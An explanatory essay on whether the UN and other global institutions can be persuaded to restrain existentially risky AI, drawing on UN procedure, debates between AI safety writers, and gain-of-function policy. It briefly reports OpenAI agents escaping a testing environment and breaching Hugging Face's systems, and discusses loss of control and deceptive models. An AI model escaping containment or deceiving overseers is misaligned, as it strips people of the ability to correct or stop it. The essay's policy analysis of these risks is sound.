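# Can global institutions be persuaded to act on existential risk from AI?

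## What it would mean for a global institution to act on AI risk

Many researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger all of humanity, and so do some of the people who build it. Because the danger would cross borders, some of them look to global institutions to contain it. Others expect these institutions to do too little or act too late. A global institution is a body through which many states make decisions or work together, such as the United Nations (UN) or a treaty agency.

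Suppose a developer showed governments an AI system with an alarming capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks unaided. The disagreement is over whether those governments would jointly restrain systems of that kind, including the ones built in their own countries. Andrew Critch and John Wentworth, two AI safety researchers, argued over this in the comments when Critch published his essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* in 2022. Critch also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called the persuadability of bodies like the UN "the biggest crux".

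On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for safeguards against AI that people could no longer control, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, described to the Council how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their testing environment and breached his company's systems, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The British foreign secretary said the executives were right, but the American delegate opposed any new global structure to constrain AI. Whether this counts as persuading a global institution to act depends on what persuasion and action mean.

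### The danger in question

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, but American officials use the word more loosely. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, applied it to the most capable AI of the day, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. An American statement about superintelligence may therefore concern products already on sale.

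Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Altman described one version to the Council, in which AI develops too quickly for people to understand what is happening or intervene (reported in Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*). Loss of control could lead to an existential catastrophe, but so could misuse of a system that remains under human control, for example if someone used AI to design a biological weapon.

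Diplomats often confuse existential risk from AI with other AI risks. In *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, the United Nations' official summary of a Security Council debate in September 2025, speakers used "existential threat" to describe the misuse or weaponization of AI, especially by armed forces, so a delegate who uses the phrase may be thinking of armed drones. In Goldberg's interview *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan, a specialist in international security at the UN Foundation, discussed how governments agree that AI carries risks but differ sharply over which ones.

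### How global institutions decide

The Charter of the United Nations divides authority between two main political bodies, the General Assembly and the Security Council. Every member state has one vote in the Assembly, which may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations that states are free to ignore. A recommendation about peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting. The Assembly's strongest power over its members is financial. It apportions the organisation's expenses, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote. The Assembly can also create subsidiary bodies, and it used that power in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, which Stokel-Walker describes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). It must refer any question of peace and security that calls for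 action to the Security Council.

A 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, gives a sense of the Assembly's reach. The resolution stressed the need to address the weapons' dangers but created no legal duties. Even so, five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China, according to Nabil's essay *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*.

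The Security Council has fifteen members and much stronger powers. All UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it may order states to cut economic relations and communications with an offender, and if such measures prove inadequate it may use force. The wording, drafted in 1945 with telegraph lines and shipping in mind, would also cover a trade in chips or a data link. The Council can also issue orders that aren't aimed at a particular offender. In 2004, without waiting for a treaty, it adopted resolution 1540, which ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups.

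A binding decision by the UN Security Council needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can block measures aimed at itself. The United States and China lead the world in AI and both hold a veto, so a binding decision on AI would need the consent of the two states it would constrain most. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the Council can put AI on its agenda with nine votes over a permanent member's objection, even if a veto would stop it from regulating AI.

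States can avoid the Council by writing a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and most treaties allow members to leave. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them, which has been in force since 2021. A framework convention can help bring in reluctant governments, because states first accept general duties and negotiate the hard limits later. The ozone convention of 1985 restricted no chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added restrictions two years later. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safety in September 2026. According to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026), he thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development and asked instead for institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

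Technical agencies have only the powers that states give them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check nuclear material in states that have signed agreements with it. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only at sites they choose to offer. The IAEA cannot punish anyone for a breach, but its board can report the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually want the inspectors. Nabil points out that Altman supported a body like the IAEA, while Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, proposed one like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A body modelled on CERN would pool research but have no authority to stop research elsewhere.

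### Five levels of action

Because these powers differ so much, "the UN should act" can mean almost anything from a speech to a blockade. The scale below orders the options by how much freedom states give up.

| Level | What states do | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | They declare a principle or name a danger | The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 |
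| Advisory body | They appoint experts to assess the evidence | Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 |
| Shared procedure | They agree to report, test or notify in the same way | Since 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, parties to a convention must warn others of nuclear accidents that could affect them |
| Binding limit | They accept a legal ban or cap on an activity | Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may not develop or stockpile such weapons |
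| Enforced limit | They add inspection and penalties to the ban | The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006 after the IAEA's board reported it |

A shared procedure can be legally binding, as the convention on nuclear accidents is. It still ranks below a binding limit because it does not restrict the activity itself: a state may run as many reactors as before, provided it notifies others when one has an accident. Action at a higher level does not guarantee a better result. The Soviet Union ratified the ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectorate, but secretly ran a very large weapons programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after inspectors had found discrepancies in its declarations, and tested a bomb in 2006.

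The scale also helps distinguish between historical precedents. In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that nuclear arms control and aviation safety prove states can agree on rules for dangerous technologies (UN News, 2025). International aviation standards are largely shared procedures, and a government that cannot follow one may notify the others of the difference without stopping flights. Airlines and their home states also benefit from common rules every day, which makes agreement easier. Under nuclear arms control, states forgo weapons they might want, which makes it the closer parallel to restraining a powerful AI system.

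Proposals for AI are similarly spread across the scale. Amodei asked the Council for shared procedures, namely common standards for testing models and a system for reporting serious incidents. He also asked for a binding limit, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for means for states to verify each other's commitments, which any enforced limit would need. Kratsios wanted governments only to share best practices. In the same month Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on what AI may do, which would be binding limits, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Türk's speech was itself a statement, so a count of official speeches in favour of limits measures only the lowest level of the scale.

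### Four meanings of "persuaded"

Persuasion has four stages: belief, priority, commitment and compliance. Officials may believe that the risk is real, rank it high among the issues competing for their attention, and commit their state to a measure that requires it to give something up. The state may then keep that commitment even when doing so becomes inconvenient.

By September 2026 the British government had met the test of belief, as far as public statements can show, but not yet the test of commitment. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that the world could not ignore the AI executives "because they are right". He also gave the subject some priority, promising to put it at the heart of Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, the following year. But Borenstein and Peltz recorded him offering a discussion aimed at common global standards,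 and he announced no limit that Britain would accept in the meantime.

The American position is harder to interpret. Kratsios told the Council that the administration was keeping the frontier of AI moving safely and responsibly, and that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. This could mean that the administration doesn't believe in an existential danger, or that it sees some danger but fears losing a race more. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. Better evidence might persuade a government that doubts the risk, but it would do much less to persuade one that refuses limits because it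 expects its rival to cheat.

A party can also commit to act on AI risk without believing that the risk is existential. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration that 18 heads of state and government had signed (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Under such a rule, a party might sign to gain market access while having no opinion about human extinction.

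Who needs to be persuaded also depends on the level of action. The UN can't be persuaded as a single actor; as Dwan told Goldberg, it tends to react once member states agree enough among themselves. A statement requires only a convinced Secretary-General. An advisory body requires a majority in the General Assembly, where the great powers have no veto. An effective binding limit requires the agreement of the governments of the countries where the leading developers work, and enforcing it requires those governments to let others check on them. Even if most states can be persuaded, the few on which a limit depends may not be.

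Optimists and pessimists about global institutions often talk past each other because they don't specify what level of action they mean. In 2022, Critch suggested that outsiders who saw surprising AI capabilities could start to help with regulation, and a shared procedure might count as such help. Wentworth asked how governments would come to prevent dangerous AI jointly, which would require at least a binding limit. A similar difference appeared in November 2026, when states meeting in Geneva gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without promising binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, judged the outcome by the survival of the negotiations and called it a significant achievement, though she allowed that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, judged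 it by the absence of a ban. He complained that states had settled for more talks in the fourteenth year of talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

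## The case that institutions can be persuaded

Optimists about global institutions argue that pessimists overestimate the obstacles, though they seldom predict that the UN will restrain AI soon. They give several reasons: officials will believe in the danger once they see alarming AI at work, people usually react to approaching disasters, no state gains from AI that nobody controls, societies have held back valuable technologies before, and governments outside the United States already regulate AI. Some of these reasons support much higher levels of action than others.

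### Showing outsiders what AI can do

Critch argued in 2022 that the first developer to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, would not have to act alone to prevent unsafe AGI, because it could enlist help before it had AGI. He was responding to some people in AI safety circles who held that this developer would have to shut down all its rivals by force, because one of them would otherwise build an unsafe version. Critch agreed with them that unsafe AGI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build it if the world allowed it.

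In Critch's account, the developer first builds systems with surprising capabilities that still fall short of AGI. This assumes progress is gradual enough to leave months or years between an alarming system and an uncontrollable one. If AI went from unimpressive to overwhelming within days, the developer would have nothing to show in time.

The developer then demonstrates these capabilities to neutral, influential people who had doubted that they were possible or worrying. Critch assumes that a company will demonstrate something that may lead to regulation of its own products. He also assumes that disbelief, rather than fear of losing to a rival state, keeps these people from acting.

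Finally, the outsiders help put regulatory ideas into effect. This requires workable ideas and outsiders with enough power to carry them out. Critch wrote that there were many viable options but did not list them, and a commenter asked him to name three. Wentworth attacked this step too, pointing out that demonstrations had not led governments to ban dangerous experiments with pathogens.

Events in 2026 followed the first part of Critch's account fairly closely. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its capacity for cyberattacks. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, confirmed that the model had broken into almost all of their classified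 systems within hours. The Trump administration then issued an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of AI models before release. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version to the public, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both.

So a demonstration led a government wary of regulation to act within months. But the administration treated the model largely as a weapon to keep out of foreign hands. That is a natural response to a cyberweapon but a poor one to a system its own builders might lose control of. Critch's argument, if it succeeds, most directly supports a shared procedure, such as common tests before release. The American reviews fall short of even that, because only one government runs them and companies may decline to take part.

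Critch conceded that governments should not be left to regulate without advice and technical help from the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, challenged him to get the pathogen experiments banned first, as the easier task. Critch replied that "from outside the universe I might take your side of this bet", but that giving up on mainstream institutions was not productive. He was defending the attempt more than predicting its success, and it is consistent to think that persuasion will probably fail but is still worth trying.

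### Forecasts that leave out the reaction

The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) had already given a more general reason for optimism in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. He argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster, an error he called sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin, and the Y2K bug, a date fault that many people feared would crash computers at the start of 2000.

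Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The other is that forecasters blur the difference between a prediction, which is what they would bet on, and a warning, which is what they expect if nobody acts. A warning doesn't alarm people much, because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster alarms them more, so forecasters have a motive to sound more pessimistic than they are.

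Schubert claimed only that the bias gives some reason to worry less, which other considerations could outweigh. Commenters offered cases in which people did sleepwalk, such as the First World War, which diplomats failed to avert even though the crisis lasted more than a month. Schubert answered that he was talking about the average case. Another commenter pointed out that finding the average would require a representative sample of predicted disasters, which nobody in the exchange had.

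Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than other concerns. States may be in conflict or hope to free-ride on each other's efforts. The problem may also prove technically harder than expected. Schubert named AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe, and competition between the United States and China is an example of conflict between states. By his criteria, then, AI is one of the cases where sleepwalking is more likely.

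Seven years later the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the evidence on AI was already in. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, wrote that many stories of AI catastrophe rested on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society does not notice the danger or does little about it. In 2023 alone, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit on the subject, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy. Barnett expected regulation to become stricter and wider as AI became more powerful, for three reasons:

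- People think ahead and often take the advice of informed experts.
- AI will improve noticeably over years, which leaves time to study failures in individual models.
- Everyone naturally cares about not being killed by AI.

He also forecast a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. Regulators might, for example, require companies to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings, or have a separate "lie detector" model evaluate its answers.

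The forecast has years left to run, and the evidence so far is mixed. The rules did not tighten steadily, since Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The measures of 2026 fit Barnett's view better, since a more capable model prompted the government to intervene again. Mantic's page of prediction-market questions, *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, listed an 82 percent chance in February 2026 that the United States would adopt rules with mechanisms for detecting AI deception before 2035. Forecasters were less sure of a more demanding outcome, compulsory evaluations in the United States before 2035. On Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*, 27 forecasters put the chance at 60 percent in October 2024, but the figure had fallen to 45 percent by June 2026.

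In the comments on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, one reader objected that the policies of 2023 did not "just happen", because people worried about AI risk had worked hard for them. Another reader proposed China as a test of whether governments would act without such advocacy, since worries about extinction had less influence there. China still regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and probe their models for bad outputs. But its testing standard did not focus on catastrophic risks. The comparison suggests that governments will regulate AI without much prompting, but that rules aimed at preventing catastrophe need advocates.

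If Barnett is right, governments will adopt national rules, some of them binding. Governments with similar rules could fairly easily align them in a shared procedure, but he gave little reason to expect a joint limit. He conceded that a strict law can still be badly designed. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who infringed no copyright, and that may have discouraged encryption research. He also conceded that no normal amount of regulation might be enough to control AI, though he saw no strong evidence for this. He expected society to struggle with subtler problems, such as AI systems' values drifting over the long term.

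In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett wrote that his views made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. A person may expect governments to respond to AI and still worry that they will overreact.

### Why a state might restrain itself

Miotti's main argument is that a government that understood the danger would not want anyone to build superintelligence, including itself. He expects a superintelligent system to pursue its own objectives with no human control over its actions, unlike a nuclear weapon, which its owner directs. The state that built it first would lose control along with everyone else. If he is right, rivals could agree on a ban out of self-interest alone, so long as each understood its own position.

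How far the argument applies depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, made this precise in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) with simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she called a suicide race, building by either player destroys everything, so both lose ten units and each builder also loses the unit it gave up. Her third game averages these two, so building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything. The table shows what one player can expect in each game.

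| Who builds | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This player alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| The rival alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, a player does better by building in the arms race and by holding back in the suicide race. When the odds of destruction are even, each player does best by copying the other, holding back if the rival holds back (0 against −1) and building if the rival builds (−6 against −10). Mutual restraint can then last, but so can a race, and the players need some way to reassure each other.

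Grace's payoffs imply the points at which one game turns into another, though she did not calculate them. If p is the probability that building destroys everything, a player who builds alone expects 9 − 20p, which is worse than the zero from mutual restraint once p exceeds 45 percent. If a rival is already building, a player expects −1 − 10p from joining in and −10 from holding back, so it joins in unless p exceeds 90 percent.

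Grace stressed that she had made these numbers up, and a loss of ten units is surely too small for extinction. If the loss is 100 units instead, a player should prefer mutual restraint to building alone once p exceeds about 8 percent. The threshold for refusing to join an existing race is still 90 percent. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10 percent. A government with similar beliefs would be close to preferring restraint, but only if it expected its rival to hold back too.

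This partly supports Miotti. Belief alone can change a government's interests, so persuading officials that the danger is real can be worthwhile. But a government can accept that nobody gains from uncontrolled AI and still expect its own engineers to keep control. It would then see itself in the arms race, where building AI is to its advantage. To persuade such a government, Miotti would have to convince it that nobody can keep control, which is harder to establish than that AI is dangerous.

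His argument supports the highest level of action, an enforced limit. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban. Countries that joined could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it. He thinks other states could monitor compliance because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space.

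Miotti concedes that Washington has little appetite for international cooperation and that most policymakers do not yet take the danger seriously. He also warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. His evidence of support is that former American officials as politically far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon called for a ban in 2025, and that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of an extinction-level threat. This support is broad, but neither Rice nor Bannon held office when they signed.

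Miotti also points out that people once said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, yet no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because ten states have still built nuclear weapons, and only South Africa dismantled the ones it had built. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop states from building it at all, because by Miotti's own account a state that had built it could no longer decide how to use it.

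### Technologies that societies held back

Grace argued that societies routinely stop valuable technologies for long periods, although many people assume this is impossible. In one of her examples, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Scientists learning to splice DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines prohibiting certain experiments. Concerns about safety or ethics have also slowed nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

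Human cloning is a helpful case because people once called it unstoppable. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the technology magazine *WIRED* regularly presented cloning as a future everyone should get used to. In 1997 it published an essay in which Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the fear of clones to racism. Grace observes that, without any explicit agreement, countries have barely pursued cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans, even though these might make them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

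She concludes from such cases that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections went on killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year. She also concludes that coordination does not require a world government. Countries may adopt similar rules because they have similar interests, or because a practice becomes shameful and people who engage in it suffer consequences.

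Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created", because they will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. They think the only choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. The three run Mechanize, a company working towards such automation, so they have a stake in the answer. Even if they are right, Barnett's 2023 forecast could still come true, since a government can require tests for deception while companies automate every job.

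Grace's examples refute the claim that people always build whatever pays. They are less convincing about AI. A country that gave up cloning lost little, but one that gave up advanced AI might expect to lose wealth and military power. Nuclear weapons most resemble AI in this respect among the technologies on her list, and restraint came after several states had acquired them. Many of her other cases are delays, some long, after which the work resumed.

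Grace would accept much of this. She did not claim that anyone could stop AI forever, and she allowed that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. She thought even this could be valuable, because researchers would have longer to work on safety, and public opinion and relations between states can change quickly. Her tentative guess was that people should try to slow AI down.

If Grace's argument succeeds, it shows that countries can impose their own limits and converge without a treaty. Those limits would be binding in the countries that adopt them, but no global institution would need to be involved, so the argument is less encouraging for someone who wants the UN to act. Grace even guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would noticeably slow AI development, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

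### Looking beyond the United States

Other optimists think pessimists pay too much attention to the United States. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complained that many people believe AI treaties are impossible, that no country can regulate AI, and that law is no longer the right way to control it. In the contributor's experience, the people who believe this are rarely lawyers, and they treat the United States as the only country that can shape international law. Yet within about three years, the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore had all passed laws governing AI. The contributor thought China's laws on deepfakes and labelling were especially significant, because Americans often say that competition with China makes such rules impossible.

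The contributor also pointed to the Cold War, when hostile states wrote the first international laws on nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. So hostility between great powers does not rule out a binding limit. But the three states could still test underground and keep their arsenals, so the treaty restricted them less than a ban on their most advanced AI would.

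The national laws listed show that governments can regulate AI, but not that these governments accept that AI poses an existential risk or would limit how capable it may become. The contributor found that they agree on principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability, but admitted that this was a minimum. Such agreement could support a statement or a shared procedure on labelling or testing, though a binding limit would still need the United States to take part.

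Grace offers a way round this last difficulty. If American leaders reject limits on AI only because they expect China to go ahead regardless, then China is well placed to reduce the risk. It could propose that both countries slow down, and the United States would agree. People who give up at this point, she argues, have considered only what Americans can do. A Chinese offer would also show whether fear of China is really what holds the American government back.

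## The case that they cannot: COVID-19 and gain-of-function research

Pessimists about global institutions often point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Virologists hope to learn how viruses might evolve and how to design vaccines, but an altered virus that escaped from a laboratory could start a pandemic. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and scientists still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident. Even then, governments did not jointly ban these experiments, so the pessimists doubt that they would jointly ban dangerous AI.

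### Wentworth's question

Wentworth objected to Critch's plan to win over outsiders with demonstrations, arguing that the world already had frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, and ideas for regulating it, but still had no ban. In 2011, for example, scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, as Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. After an outcry, researchers working on the virus voluntarily stopped for about a year, and the American government wrote new rules for such work before the experiments resumed.

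Wentworth asked Critch for a model of how a company's demonstration would lead world governments to work together to prevent dangerous AI. Such a model would need a chain of causes that explains who sees the demonstration, what power they have, and why other governments would follow them. Critch covered the first link in his essay but said little about the rest.

Wentworth thought gain-of-function research was a much easier problem than AI, because people know what a plague looks like and why to fear it, whereas the AI problems that worried him most are hard to notice. Nor does anyone stand to make a fortune from more dangerous viruses. He argued that if governments cannot manage the easier problem, they are unlikely to manage the harder one. This only works if the two problems require the same abilities, which most of the replies dispute.

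### Pandemic policy as a practice run

Nate Soares developed the argument six months later in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), posted under the name So8res. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A warning shot is a visible, survivable AI incident that shows the danger of a much worse one, and Soares treated the pandemic as the biological equivalent. In early 2021 he had advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to work on government policy towards biological risks "because this is a practice-run for AI".

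He thought gain-of-function research was a far easier test for governments than AI. Public money often pays for the research, so governments could stop much of it by withdrawing the funding. He put its economic support at "half-a-dozen researchers" who thought it was cool and might be helpful. A pandemic had also just happened, so nobody needed an abstract argument to see that pandemics are bad. By contrast, enormous commercial interests favour rushing ahead with AI, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is harder to follow.

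By October 2022, Soares judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". The world was nowhere near a global ban, and governments still funded experiments that he thought made things worse while spending little on measures that might help, such as vaccine infrastructure. One commenter added that President Biden's original spending plans included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress did not approve it. Another pointed out that Congress had still approved smaller sums.

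In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on where COVID-19 came from. They argue that even a remote chance that gain-of-function experiments had killed millions of people should have been enough for a ban, because few researchers do this work and society has gained almost nothing from it. Many microbiologists dispute that society has gained so little, and if they are right, a government could have declined to ban the research without being incompetent.

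Soares knew of two reasons why others remained hopeful. One was that governments may need to do only a little to make AI go well, and need not do it precisely. He admitted that he did not really understand this view. A commenter offered one version, arguing that a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and so could shape AI everywhere for some years without worldwide cooperation.

The other reason was that effective altruists had only just begun to advise governments on pandemics, and that in twenty years their advisers would be senior enough to be heard. Soares had some sympathy with this but doubted that good advisers make much difference. He wrote that anyone who expects governments to respond better to the next warning needs to explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

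### Why nuclear weapons are a poor precedent

Optimists often reply that states contained nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky partly accepted the comparison in remarks that a commenter quoted under Soares's post. He said that uranium cannot be mined in every country, centrifuges are hard to build, and the few great powers that had the bomb did not want anyone else to get it. If only a few places can make the chips for training AI, governments might be able to control it in a similar way.

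But nuclear bombs, he added, did not "produce streams of gold and then ignite the atmosphere" once the flow passed a point that nobody could predict. A state gains no wealth from building more warheads and knows what they do, whereas allowing more powerful AI may make it richer with each step until one ends in catastrophe. The state can't tell beforehand which step that will be, and stopping early means giving up a visible gain to avoid a danger that the last several steps did not reveal.

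Yudkowsky would be more cheerful about a few great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AI brought no more wealth than weaker AI, if progress depended on hardware alone (in fact, better software can keep reducing the hardware needed), and if the button that destroyed the world were clearly labeled. Grace's games about building AI show why the label matters. Her players know the odds of destruction, so they can work out whether to hold back. But if the odds are unknown and rise as AI improves, two governments that both want to avoid disaster may still disagree about when to stop.

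This contrast is a separate argument from the one about COVID-19. Even if governments had banned gain-of-function research in 2021, Yudkowsky could still say that they had dealt with a danger that everyone could recognise and nobody profited from.

### What governments did about the research

The American government has restricted gain-of-function research twice, once before the pandemic and once well after it. In October 2014, following accidents with anthrax and smallpox at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a review for such grants, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The pause shows that a government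 can react within months to incidents much smaller than a pandemic, but also that it can easily reverse its decision.

COVID-19 produced no such quick response. A 2021 Senate bill would have made the pause permanent and cut off federal money to any institution that did the research, but it stalled, as one commenter on Soares's post noted. In May 2024 the White House announced stricter reviews, prompted by the pandemic and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. The new rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before (*Science* article, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)).

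President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order on what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the University of Maine, the NIH then announced that it would stop supporting such work in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest until a new policy was ready. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, cautiously supported the order, while other experts complained that its vague wording could also stop useful and fairly safe studies.

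The new policy took fourteen months. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, federal agencies may not pay for an experiment that meets two conditions:

- It aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or reviving an extinct one.
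- It could seriously harm society, for example by damaging public health, agriculture or the economy.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks the policy rules out bird flu experiments like those that began the controversy in 2011. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he also welcomed a footnote that extends the ban to mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules.

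The ban has large gaps because it applies only to federally funded work. A private laboratory that takes no federal money may continue, although the government "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar safeguards. An institution that takes federal money must report dangerous work funded by others but need not stop it. The U.S. Government acknowledged that only new legislation could stop all such research by American organisations, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed that legislation as outstanding on 17 November.

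Much also depends on how experiments are classified. An experiment that merely has the "potential" to produce one of the seven outcomes can be funded if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. The distinction between potential and substantial risk is therefore critical, and no list of pathogens settles it, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The NIH has kept potentially dangerous projects on hold until it sets its own detailed requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

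The main professional society for microbiologists in the United States opposed the policy, arguing that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The research therefore had more defenders than the half-dozen Soares mentions, but they did not amount to an industry.

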